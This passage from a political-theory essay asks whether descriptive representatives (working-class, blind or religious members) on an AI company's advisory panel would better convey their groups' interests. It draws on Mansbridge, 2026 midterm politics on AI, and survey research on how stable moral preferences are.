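A direct test would compare what members of a group tell a developer's staff with what they tell one another. The consultations that developers have described provide little evidence on this. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise ranked prewritten replies, so they had little to withhold. Anthropic's talks with clergy and scholars let participants speak freely, but these participants are probably more at ease with professionals at a technology company than most members of their communities would be, so their frankness doesn't establish that other members would be equally frank.

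### Class

The office cleaner differs from the company's staff in class as well as religion, and the case for a communicative gap over AI is strongest for class. Mansbridge attributes the growing distance between classes partly to the decline of unions and industry, and suggests that it may help explain the rise of authoritarian populists. These leaders are often not working-class, but they say what some working-class people think and rarely hear from other politicians. Carnes and Lupu point out in *What Do Voters Think About the Descriptive Underrepresentation of the Working Class?* that politicians in most democracies are far wealthier and better educated than the people they represent. A panel of lawyers, ethicists and engineers would also overrepresent wealthier and better-educated people, probably to a greater degree.

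The people who would be missing are also those with the least trust in AI on the measures above. There is some reason to think their presence would matter. Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, considers the evidence clear that legislators from working-class backgrounds represent working-class constituents better than other legislators do, at least in work beyond recorded votes. But that evidence concerns what legislators do for constituents, and they might do it by drawing on their own experience, without anyone confiding in them. The claim that class makes people less candid about AI is still an inference from low trust and social distance.

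The inference is more convincing for some decisions. Suppose a warehouse uses the AI model to assign shifts, and the panel has to advise on how far the model should follow the employer's instructions when they harm a worker. A packer has found a way to trick the system into giving her a break. The panel needs to know this, because it shows where the employer's instructions have become intolerable. But she has every reason to keep it from someone who calls from the AI company, since the employer is the company's customer. She might tell a former packer, whereas an ethicist who has never worked in a warehouse may not think to ask.

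### Where communication breaks down

Distrust could interrupt the packer's message between her and a panel member, between that member and the rest of the panel, or between the public and the developer. A descriptive member can help with the first two. If no one on the panel has done warehouse work, the packer has to confide in a lawyer or in nobody, and the Oakland experiment gives some reason to expect that she would confide more in someone with a similar background. The member must still work to stay in touch, because a union official who left the packing line twenty years ago may seem as remote to her as the lawyer does.

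A former packer on the panel can correct a misunderstanding as soon as it arises. If an engineer proposes that workers report unfair shifts through the app, the packer can explain that their supervisor reads the reports. The others can question her, which they could not do with a written summary of interviews, and over several meetings they may learn how to interpret what she says. This works less well if she is the only working-class member and feels that the others are humoring her.

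The public's distrust of the developer is different, because reducing it depends on what the developer does with the advice. Gay's results for Congress suggested that trust in a member does not easily spread to the institution. *Working Class Inclusion*, which combines surveys from across Latin America with experiments in Argentina and Mexico, finds that working-class legislators improved citizens' opinion of government when policy also served working-class interests. When it didn't, citizens reacted to those legislators with distrust and backlash.

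If the same holds for advisers, a developer that appoints a former packer and ignores her could both waste the seat and lose other packers' trust. They might conclude that she had lent her name to the company, and stop telling her things. The comparison is loose, because legislators vote on laws and people may blame them for the outcome, whereas an adviser can say that the company overruled her. But other packers would see only that one of them had joined the panel and nothing had changed.

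### Which groups and decisions qualify

On present evidence, the case that distrust over AI itself impairs communication is strongest for working-class people, especially in decisions about how employer-controlled models treat workers. The evidence about communication is much better for Black Americans, but it comes from politics and medicine. It would apply most naturally to decisions about medical advice, which a fifth of American adults now seek from chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Women's lower support for industry-funded research is weaker evidence of impaired communication, especially since Haynes found that women were no more willing to contact a woman representative. Young adults are unusually suspicious of businesses that use AI, but none of the evidence here suggests that they keep their suspicions to themselves.

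The effect of distrust depends as much on the kind of decision as on the group. People of any background can discuss with a stranger, at no risk, whether a model should send an angry email at once or ask first. Distrust is more likely to distort their answers when the panel needs to know about illness, debt, trouble at work or other matters that people have reason to conceal.

These figures do not separate out disabled people or religious believers, the two groups proposed for the panel's reserved seats. The blind man's experience of complaining to designers without result is a good reason to suspect a gap, and the company could find out whether other disabled users have had the same experience. For believers, the proposer would first need to identify something they tell one another about the model but do not tell the company.

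## How can a descriptive representative serve interests not yet articulated?

Mansbridge's other condition concerns issues on which people haven't yet worked out what they want, unlike the warehouse packer, who knows what she is hiding from the AI company. The company might ask the panel how the model should describe photographs to blind users, including whether it should guess a stranger's age, mention his scar, or say that he looks annoyed. Many blind people may never have thought about this, and perhaps no disability organization has taken a position. A blind panel member would have no instructions to follow, and nobody could later accuse her of breaking a promise.

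After the fall of communism in Eastern and Central Europe, many issues were new, and neither candidates nor parties had settled positions on them. These are Mansbridge's three marks of an uncrystallized interest. Hundreds of new parties were trying to decide what they stood for. One Polish party called itself Party X, and another described itself as "slightly West of center". Voters could hardly have guessed from that name or description how either party would vote on, for example, the sale of a state-owned shipyard.

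All three marks describe politics, so an issue can have all three even when the people affected know exactly what they want.

### Choosing by likeness

Mansbridge advises voters in this position to choose someone who resembles them in whatever ways seem likely to matter, such as region, class or ethnicity. They can then hope the representative will react to surprises much as they would. Mansbridge thinks the United States originally based representation on geography partly for this reason.

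When an unexpected issue arises, the representative consults their own reactions. Mansbridge calls this introspective representation, in which legislators act on what they have concluded is right for their constituents and the country. It is common in the United States, where weak party discipline lets legislators make up their own minds. Voters exercise power mainly by selecting the right person, since they can't threaten to punish a representative over an issue they haven't thought of.

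In 1981 Mansbridge asked a rural Illinois legislator how he knew what his constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment. He replied that he came from the district and that "they were brought up the same way that I am". He had not consulted them, and the amendment had not been on the agenda when they elected him. A Black legislator similarly told the political scientist Richard Fenno that when he voted his conscience as a Black man, he necessarily represented the Black community.

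Both men sound very sure of themselves, and legislators may misjudge how typical they are. Mansbridge accepts that the method works only as well as the shared characteristics match the interests of most constituents. That match will vary by issue and may be poor on some questions about AI.

Voters therefore look for more than one sign of likeness. Fenno's legislator signaled his background through his accent, gestures and choice of words as well as his skin color. Some African Americans did not see Colin Powell as a person who would act as they would, partly because his family came from the West Indies. Politicians also imitate these signs. In Texas, President Gerald Ford once tried and failed to show Mexican American voters that he appreciated their food by eating a tamale.

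An AI company filling a reserved seat would be worse at reading such signs than voters are, because most of its staff would not belong to the group. It might appoint a blind executive whom most blind users would see as having little in common with them. Asking blind users whom they would choose would reduce this risk. Mansbridge wants communication during selection to be open and accurate because introspective representatives may have little contact with constituents afterward.

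In 2023 Mansbridge extended the argument to negotiation. Negotiators usually begin with declared positions, but they can often agree with fewer concessions by finding the interests behind those positions, which they may not have fully recognized. For example, the blind panel member might ask for the model to guess strangers' ages, and an engineer might object that it often guesses wrong. On reflection, the panel member might realize that she mostly wants to know how formally to greet people, and that a description of their clothes would be enough. A sighted member arguing on her behalf could easily have kept asking for age guesses.

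### The Confederate flag patent

In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms used an amendment to an unrelated bill to try to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun of Illinois, the only Black senator, argued vehemently against the amendment and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes to defeat it.

The patent had not been a political issue in Illinois or the country, and Moseley-Braun had almost certainly never mentioned it in her campaign. She had no need to fear the voters if she stayed silent, because the amendment would then have passed unnoticed. She later used the episode to strengthen her support among Democrats, but Mansbridge thinks she acted mainly because her experience led her to notice the flag and take offense. That experience also helped her find words that changed other senators' minds.

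This is good evidence that a descriptive representative can notice what sympathetic colleagues miss. It is weaker evidence about unformed interests, because Black Americans already had a settled view of the Confederate flag, which Moseley-Braun applied to a proposal that nobody had been watching for. Apparently nobody pointed out the proposal to the white senators, but one of them could have done the same if someone had.

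Mansbridge also expects members of an affected group to press harder on issues that affect it. When Anita Hill accused Clarence Thomas, a nominee to the Supreme Court, of sexual harassment, members of the House of Representatives had had no chance to campaign on the matter. Women members took decisive action, marching up the Senate steps to demand a delay. Barney Frank, an openly gay congressman, suggested to Mansbridge that belonging to the affected group also gives a legislator a certain moral force on issues that colleagues have not thought through. On a panel, this could do harm as well as good. If the other nine members know nothing about blindness, they may defer to the blind member even when her reaction is unusual among blind people.

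### The Black Maternal Health Caucus

One senator was enough to stop an amendment, but putting a new issue on the agenda usually takes several legislators. Black women in the United States are about three times as likely as white women to die of pregnancy-related conditions. Shalon Irving, a Black scientist, died of such a condition three weeks after giving birth. Her friend Lauren Underwood won a seat in Congress in 2018 and cofounded the Black Maternal Health Caucus, as Kornberg (2026) recounts in *Stuck*, a book about Congress. Underwood then sponsored the 2021 "Momnibus", a package of bills on matters ranging from housing and transportation to racial bias in prenatal care.

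Caucuses are voluntary groups of legislators with a common interest, and Congress already had one for Black members and another for women's issues. *Sister Space* (Brown, Clark and colleagues, 2023) argues that each was organized around a single identity, which left little room for problems specific to Black women. The researchers studied 10,073 tweets from Black congresswomen and found that many based their advocacy on their own lives. Cori Bush wrote that her son had spent his first days on a ventilator. The tweets show how these legislators explained their work to the public, but not whether colleagues without such experiences would have done the same.

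Mansbridge says the caucus "perfectly exemplifies" innovation on an uncrystallized issue, and she stresses that it depended on Black women in Congress talking to one another. But the problem was already known. The existing women's caucus had already worked on maternal health, according to CAWP, a research center on women in politics at Rutgers University, and federal health officials collected figures on the deaths. The caucus seems to have supplied political attention more than knowledge. Underwood similarly told Kornberg that Congress works on "the issues that its members raise".

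The 2021 package did not become law, though the House passed some of its provisions as part of a larger bill. A later version began with more than 180 House cosponsors, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lauren Underwood. In 2023 Mansbridge reported that candidates often took campaign positions on Black maternal health, childcare and sexual harassment, and credited this to the growing number of women and Black people in office. Voters who care about these issues can now choose candidates by their positions, so they have less need to choose candidates who resemble them.

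### Gender quotas and parental leave

Striking cases can't show how often descriptive representatives change policy. The political scientist Ana Catalano Weeks has studied this more systematically, using laws that require parties to include a certain share of women among their candidates. *When Do Quotas Matter?* (Weeks 2022) builds on Mansbridge's idea of uncrystallized interests to explain why parties neglect some issues. Parties in wealthy democracies compete mainly along class lines. An issue that divides a party's own supporters distracts from that contest, so leaders have little reason to raise it. If the people who want change are also underrepresented and can't form a new party, the issue stays off the agenda. Weeks calls this a "political market failure".

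Parental leave fits this description. Across several countries, 39 percent of women and 30 percent of men rejected the idea that preschool children are likely to suffer when their mother works, according to WAPPP Wire's *Quotas Matter* (2017), a report on a seminar by Weeks. The gap appears within both left-wing and right-wing parties. Weeks therefore expected quotas to change policy on parental leave but not on issues that already divided left from right.

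To test this, Weeks compared changes in countries that adopted quotas with changes over the same period in countries that did not. The estimated effect of the quotas was 19 additional weeks of paid leave that either parent could take or that was reserved for fathers, according to Clayton's (2023) review of Weeks's book *Making Gender Salient*. *The Effects of Gender Quota Laws on Work–Family Policies* (Weeks, 2022) reports larger shifts where quotas had brought in more women, and no change in overall social spending, which parties already contested. In early results described by WAPPP Wire, France spent about $500 more per child on childcare and $300 less on family allowances, while Portugal spent about $40 more on childcare and $125 less on allowances.

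*Quotas and Party Priorities* (Weeks 2018), an earlier study, makes these results harder to interpret. It matched 20 parties in countries that adopted quotas with 20 similar parties in countries that did not, using data from 1969 to 2011. After a quota law, the share of a party's manifesto about social justice rose by 5.6 percentage points, more than doubling for a party that started at the average of 5 percent. New women members can't explain the change, because the laws had not yet increased the number of women in these parties. French parties, for example, could pay a fine instead of complying. Weeks suggests that the laws and their press coverage prompted party leaders to compete on gender equality.

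Clayton also suggests that countries may adopt quotas when they are already becoming more interested in equality. Weeks found no rise in attention to social justice in the elections before the laws took effect, which counts against a slow change in attitudes. A sudden change could still have produced both the quotas and the new manifestos.

Promises in a manifesto are easy to make, however, while changing parental leave requires drafting, money and allies. The number of women did seem to matter for such changes. In *How Gender Quotas Broaden the Political Agenda*, Weeks describes more than 60 interviews with politicians, officials and activists in Belgium and Portugal, which had quotas, and in Austria and Italy, which Weeks chose as similar countries without them. Most interviewees agreed that many men supported policies to help working parents but that women took the lead on them. A Belgian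 senator said childcare had received little attention when only a few women sat on the relevant committee but had since become one of the biggest items in the budget. Women often led reforms in Austria and Italy too, according to *How Gender Quota Laws Change Work–Family Policies* (Weeks, 2022), but there were fewer women, especially on the right.

These interviews support Mansbridge's claim that members of an affected group press harder. They offer less support for the claim that such members discover interests nobody had articulated, because the survey answers had already shown what many women thought. The women in these parliaments also had votes and, in Belgium, ministries, which a member of an advisory panel would not have.

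### Interests that others keep off the agenda

Women's views on parental leave were uncrystallized by Mansbridge's three marks, even though women had already formed them, because parties had avoided the issue. In 1963 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power includes the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision. Mansbridge cites them in a footnote, where she suggests that descriptive representatives may be most effective on uncrystallized issues when dominant groups have kept those issues off the agenda. This seems plausible, since members of the excluded group are likely to know about the issue and have a reason to raise it. But a group that has not yet worked out its demands needs different help from one whose demands others suppress.

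Warehouse packers might all want the AI model to explain why it gave them a particular shift. The company might never raise this with the panel, because the employers who buy the model would object. A survey could establish that packers want an explanation, and a union lawyer who had never packed a box could argue for it. Unless the panel had the power to choose its own topics and publish its advice, a former packer on it could do little more than the lawyer. In 2023 Mansbridge agreed with critics that the 1999 article had paid too little attention to situations where only power can counteract power.

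In the blind users' case, by contrast, many answers to a survey about descriptions of strangers would be guesses about something the respondents had only just considered. Blind users would need to try several kinds of description, discuss them with each other and perhaps change their minds. A blind member could begin this work and notice problems that a sighted researcher might not think to ask about. She would need time and other blind people to talk to more than she would need control of the agenda.

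Many issues involve both neglected and unformed interests. People seldom work out detailed demands on a subject they expect nobody to discuss, so prolonged neglect can leave an interest unformed. Black women knew without a caucus that they wanted to survive childbirth, but someone still had to work out what a package of bills should contain.

### Do representatives create the interests they speak for?

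Mansbridge's argument treats the representative as a guide to what constituents would want if they considered the issue. The political theorist Lisa Disch doubts that representation works this way. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* (2012), she argues that representatives help create the interests they claim merely to stand for. She cites research on how citizens learn about politics, which finds that groups form and define their interests in response to representatives' proposals.

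Suppose the blind panel member dislikes guesses about strangers' moods, and the company removes them on her advice. A year later, most blind users say they would find such guesses intrusive. She appears to have predicted their view, but they may hold it only because they are used to a model that works as she prefers. If another blind person had held the seat and asked for more guesses, users might have come to depend on them, and that member would have seemed just as representative. Mansbridge judges introspective representatives by whether they act as their constituents would like, but here the constituents' preferences partly depend on what the representative did.

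Representatives can also influence who belongs to the group. In one tweet about maternal health, Cori Bush wrote of "Black birthing people" and Black trans people as well as Black mothers. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that Black congresswomen also speak for people who don't share their characteristics. The tweet also fits Disch's view, because another founder of the cause might have defined its constituency differently.

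Mansbridge, citing Disch's later work, agrees that descriptive representation creates constituencies as well as reflecting them. The best reply is that leaving the seat empty would not prevent this. The model has to describe photographs somehow, and if no blind person helps decide how, the engineers' choices will shape what blind users come to expect. A blind member at least knows what it is like to depend on the descriptions, and will have to use the result. This doesn't make her typical, but it gives her a better starting point than the engineers.

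Disch also rejects the idea that representatives should only report what people already want. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch says that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), Disch proposes judging the legitimacy of representation by its reflexivity, roughly how far the system draws out and responds to objections from the represented. The AI company could apply this test by publishing the member's advice, letting blind users switch between styles of description, and revisiting the question after they have tried them.

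As a further safeguard, Mansbridge suggests including a range of members from each group, especially while an issue is taking its "first, and possibly defining, shape". Her example is a commission on the status of women in Illinois, which proposed a bill that made rape within marriage a crime and required a man accused of rape to prove that the woman had consented. The commission's members disagreed politically and included the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly, but only one of the 16 was a Black woman. The change in the burden of proof raised particular difficulties for Black women, given the history of lynching and the racism of many police forces. Mansbridge is not sure that the commission discussed these difficulties in any depth, if at all.

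One reserved seat can't provide such a range. But the company could bring together a dozen blind users who differed in age, how long they had been blind and what they used the model for. They could try out the descriptions and argue about them before the panel met, and the member could then report their disagreements as well as their conclusions. Mansbridge calls this "enclave" deliberation, and values it because people with a shared experience can develop ideas together before defending them to others who may be indifferent or hostile. The group would still shape what other blind users came to expect, but the member would learn whether others shared her dislike of mood guesses before the company built that preference into the model.

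## Are questions about AI's values uncrystallized?

AI as a whole is too broad a subject to call crystallized or uncrystallized. A voter may have a firm view on the data center being built beside her farm but none on whether a chatbot should help a student write a cruel message to a classmate. Mansbridge's three marks of an uncrystallized issue (it is new, candidates have not taken public positions on it, and parties are not organized around it) only make sense when applied to one question at a time.

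### Data centers and the 2026 midterms

American politicians have taken sides most clearly on data centers, the computing facilities that AI models run on. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers before the November 2026 midterms, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who had received $4.5 million of AI money, lost to an opponent whose ads called her "Data Center Darline". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day, 42 percent of registered voters rated limits on building AI data centers as very important or their top issue, according to Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026).

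Newsweek also scored sitting members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on their votes and public statements. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The party averages were close in the other four categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. The AI industry's supporters also backed both parties, spending $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

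In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their general attitude and found a much sharper party divide. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed critical. But Mathur gave each member a single label, and sponsoring a bill for stronger safeguards was usually enough to count as critical. One such bill was the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal President Trump's executive order on a national AI framework. It had 35 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republican ones, according to AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards*. A member's view of who should regulate AI could therefore determine how Mathur labeled their overall attitude.

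Mathur calls the method subjective. After Mathur emailed members to check the labels, anxious staffers said that "critical" was an oversimplification, and a dozen Democrats left the group with that label. Either these politicians had not decided where they stood, or they did not want voters to know.

The parties' disagreement about regulation is at least a few years old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican local policymakers already supported government regulation of AI less than Democrats did in 2022 and 2023. Positions on data centers formed faster. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) reports that in December 2025, a spokesperson for Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez declined to say whether she supported a moratorium on building them. By May 2026, she was campaigning for one and had gone to a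 congressional hearing with jars of brown water from a Georgia county that has a Meta data center, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026).

The parties are not fully united even here. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium on data centers in his state, while Trump wrote that communities opposed to them "want to be backwards and poor", according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Still, a voter who cares about data centers can now find out where most candidates stand.

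### Jobs, children and the likely candidates for 2028

Politicians talk about jobs nearly as much as data centers, but they have less to propose about jobs. Vice President JD Vance, a likely Republican candidate in 2028, expects AI to make workers more productive and says it "will never replace human beings", according to Stokel-Walker. Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna, possible Democratic candidates, want new policies to protect workers whom AI displaces. In Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, complained of a "dearth of leadership" among elected officials. The public is clearer about the problem than politicians are about how to solve it. In June 2026, 71 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years,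 up from 64 percent in 2024.

Many likely candidates have avoided taking a position. About half of the potential Democratic contenders, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, did not respond when Axios asked about Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a pause, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Rahm Emanuel replied, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Republicans differ too. Vance warns that excessive regulation would help China and entrench the biggest companies, while Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida favors rules to protect consumers from AI harms, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

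Children's use of chatbots has drawn similar complaints from both parties. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, called for restricting how AI bots interact with underage users. Greg Landsman, a Democratic representative from Ohio, told NOTUS that the government was failing to protect families from chatbots "saying dangerous things to our kids". Even if everyone agrees that children need protection, the AI panel still has much to decide. Suppose a 15-year-old tells the model that classmates are bullying him and asks it not to alert his parents. Paxton and Landsman could both promise to protect him and still disagree about what the model should do.

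### How a model should behave

Politicians have given far less attention to how a model itself should behave. None of the five categories in Newsweek's scoring directly covers how a model should weigh a user's wishes against harm to other people, though "safety" might include some of it. This is weak evidence that candidates have no view, because a politician could have discussed the matter without any journalist making it a category. But it suggests that voters can't yet easily compare candidates on this question.

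Whether a model should voice political opinions is closer to party politics. In a 2025 speech in Paris, Vance listed preventing the use of AI for "ideological censorship" as one of the administration's four priorities. But opposing censorship doesn't settle what a model should do when a user asks whether abortion is wrong. It could give an opinion, decline, or set out the main arguments. A devout believer might think that setting out the arguments takes sides, because it presents a moral truth as one option among several.

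Politicians have also begun to discuss whether AI should ever hold decision-making power, but mostly in terms of catastrophe. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Anthropic's Claude graded the statements first, and Amram checked the House grades less thoroughly than the Senate grades. A senator can take such risks seriously without having decided whether an AI system may refuse someone a loan.

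Public opinion is more definite about weapons. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The principle that a human should decide whom to kill is much older than AI, which may be why people could apply it readily.

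| Question | New to the agenda? | Candidates' positions | Party alignment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centers | No longer | Many, often specific | Clear in Congress, with exceptions | Mostly crystallized |
| Jobs | Old worry, new cause | Shared goals, few detailed remedies | Weak | Crystallizing |
| Children's use of chatbots | Fairly new | Calls for protection from both parties | Little sign of any | Crystallized on the aim, not on the model's conduct |
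| User's wishes against harm to others | Yes | Hard for voters to compare | Little sign of any | Probably uncrystallized |
| Voicing political opinions | Fairly new | Republican leaders oppose ideological bias | Perhaps forming | Starting to crystallize |
| Holding decision-making power | Yes, except for weapons | A few, mostly about superintelligence | Unclear | Mostly uncrystallized |

Politicians have the most settled positions on the questions that an AI company's panel is least likely to face. Data centers raise no question about AI values, since a model's values are the same wherever the company puts its computers. The panel would work mostly on the questions in the bottom half of the table, where its members could rely least on existing party or candidate positions.

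### How political scientists measure crystallization

Because the three marks describe only politics, political scientists also look for signs of unformed views in people's survey answers. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most people's political opinions fit together less consistently than those of elites. He also examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions several times over four years. On some issues, many switched sides so often that they seemed to be guessing. Later researchers also checked whether a small change of wording alters people's answers and how many people say they don't know.

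Views about AI in general look fairly stable by one measure. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI was between 50 and 52 percent in every Pew Research Center survey from 2023 to 2026. But that share can stay steady even when many people change their minds, if they do so in opposite directions. How stable views look also depends on the question. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in polling by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year.

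Some of the trouble is that people think of different things when asked about "AI". In 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 American adults a standard polling question, whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and a fifth disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Those who had thought of their own daily experience gave almost the opposite answers from those who had thought of society. Many of these people may have had settled opinions about different things, so a result that changes with the wording doesn't always mean opinions are weak.

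"Don't know" answers can mislead too, because people often answer questions they have barely considered. In June 2026, only 14 percent of adults told Pew Research Center that they were not sure how AI would affect the number of jobs, but that doesn't prove that most people had formed a view. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates that even people who were very interested in AI had a 59.8 percent chance of not having heard of the European Union's AI rules. Yet 72.9 percent of people who thought current regulation was too strict still supported legal requirements for AI. People seem to support having rules long before they form an opinion about what the rules should contain.

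*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) provides the best evidence on consistency, using provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into 11 groups by their wider values and social position, without using their opinions of AI, then measured the share of each group that thought AI was good for humanity. The shares ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 percent, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. Optimism about science predicted favorable views of AI in every country, so opinions of AI are not random, but a person's broad outlook leaves much of their opinion of AI unexplained.

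The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* offers another test of crystallization. In February and March 2026, the Center asked 1,330 Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24 percent. The share was 22 percent among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with 7 and 6 percent, respectively, on immigration. The Center suggests that AI may be too new for party lines to have formed. But 73 percent of Democrats and only 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the narrowest in the survey, yet most people still answered along party lines. The question also covered regulation in general, and people can have a firm opinion about which politician would handle it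 better without having any idea what the rules should be.

None of these surveys tested the questions in the bottom half of the table closely enough. A proper test would put one of these questions, such as the bullied teenager's request for secrecy, to the same people several times in different words. *The As-If Machine* (2026) compared issues in a similar way and concluded from four measures that attitudes toward science funding were more crystallized than attitudes toward the cybersecurity of satellites.

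When people think issues over, they can evidently change their views on a familiar welfare policy as much as on a new technology, so AI does not stand out on this possible test of whether views are crystallized. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants reflected on three policies and discussed them in groups. On average, they moved 0.34 points toward opposing facial recognition and 0.33 points toward opposing work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Their views on ending federal funding for public broadcasting barely changed.

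### Asking the same moral question ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people the kind of moral question whose answers might guide an AI system. They showed participants pairs of imaginary patients who needed a kidney transplant and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs came up in every session, but the researchers changed the order of the patients and of their details so that participants would be less likely to recognize the pairs.

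In one hard case from the second experiment, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Overall, participants chose A 63 percent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as how often a person made their own more common choice, so someone who chose A eight times out of ten was 80 percent stable. Average stability was 86 to 88 percent on the three hard cases and at least 99 percent on the three easy ones. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis were perfectly stable on all six.

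Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. They took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice on a hard case. Their choices were also less stable when they gave the two patients' claims nearly equal weight, as Boerstler and colleagues estimated from their other answers. Some may have been indifferent between the two, which would make their changing answers reasonable, although the choice would still matter to the patients.

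The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, models from two of the same person's sessions gave the same prediction for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with about 73 percent for models of two different people. People seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. This comparison probably exaggerates how changeable they were, because each single-session model was fitted to only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of their sessions.

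A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports the main result. It analyzed 404 people who had each completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. An AI system learning from their answers would ideally follow changes due to reflection and ignore those due to tiredness, but the choices alone don't show which is which.

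These experiments do not show that people's interests in AI are uncrystallized. Doctors and ethicists have argued for decades about who should get scarce organs, and participants still wavered, apparently because the choices were hard. Participants also had nothing at stake, so kidney patients might have answered more consistently, or differently.

The results raise a problem for introspective representation. A blind panel member who consults her own reaction to a description of a stranger's face might react differently two weeks later, especially if it was a close call. The company could ask her again before changing the model, and could also ask other blind users more than once. It probably shouldn't use a chatbot to ask them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities toward personal concerns, even though the model's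 instructions named no values and told it to leave the recommendation to the participant.

### Old values in a new setting

Perhaps none of these questions is new. People argued about privacy, fairness, free speech and who should have authority over whom long before chatbots existed, and disability organizations and churches have published a great deal on these subjects. If people's values on such matters are already settled, the AI panel needs someone to look them up, which a well-read lawyer could do.

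John P. Nelson makes a strong case for part of this view in *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that opinions about a new technology may change quickly as people learn about it, but the values behind those opinions tend to last. In a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, over 90 percent supported freedom of speech, freedom of religion, gender equality and equal access to civil rights, and over 80 percent supported privacy and the protection of minority interests. Nelson thinks AI policy should start from such "public values" instead of inventing new principles.

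Sometimes a shared value is enough to settle a question. Few people defend publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, and it makes little difference whether a camera or an AI model produced them. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing either kind, by 409 votes to 2. Similarly, in the easy kidney cases, nearly everyone always chose the patient who would gain 15 more years of life, had more dependents and had waited longer.

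Shared values give much less guidance when they conflict. Suppose a blind man photographs the strangers at his café table, one of whom has a scar across his face, and asks the model to describe them. Equal access is a reason to mention the scar, since every sighted customer can see it, but privacy is a reason to leave it out, since the stranger never agreed to have a company's computers analyze his face. Someone could fully support both values and still not know what the model should do. An older custom helps a little, since few people would object if a sighted friend mentioned the scar. But the friend would not send the photograph to a company, and could not describe strangers to thousands of other people in one afternoon.

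Nelson accepts that people disagree vehemently about what fairness requires in practice, and recommends letting citizens deliberate about how their values apply. Flanders and Nungsari's survey also shows that the same value can lead to different conclusions. Among the people they call secular moderate pluralists, those who reasoned more secularly thought better of AI. Among people who trusted institutions and joined civic groups, the more secular ones seemed to think worse of it, though that result was less certain.

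So the objection is right about values but mostly wrong about how they apply, which is what an AI company has to decide. For example, a widower might ask the model whether his late wife is in heaven. His church may have taught an answer for centuries, and the lawyer on the panel could look it up in an afternoon. But the widower may not know whether he wants to hear that answer from the model until he has asked.

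## Do views about AI follow existing social divisions?

A fellow churchgoer on the AI panel could stand in for the widower only if churchgoers tend to react alike when a model answers a question about heaven. When an issue is so new that nobody has taken a position on it, people may end up disagreeing in ways unrelated to religion, race, gender or class. A panel member who shares one of those characteristics with a group would then be no better than anyone else at predicting the group's reactions.

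### When likeness predicts agreement

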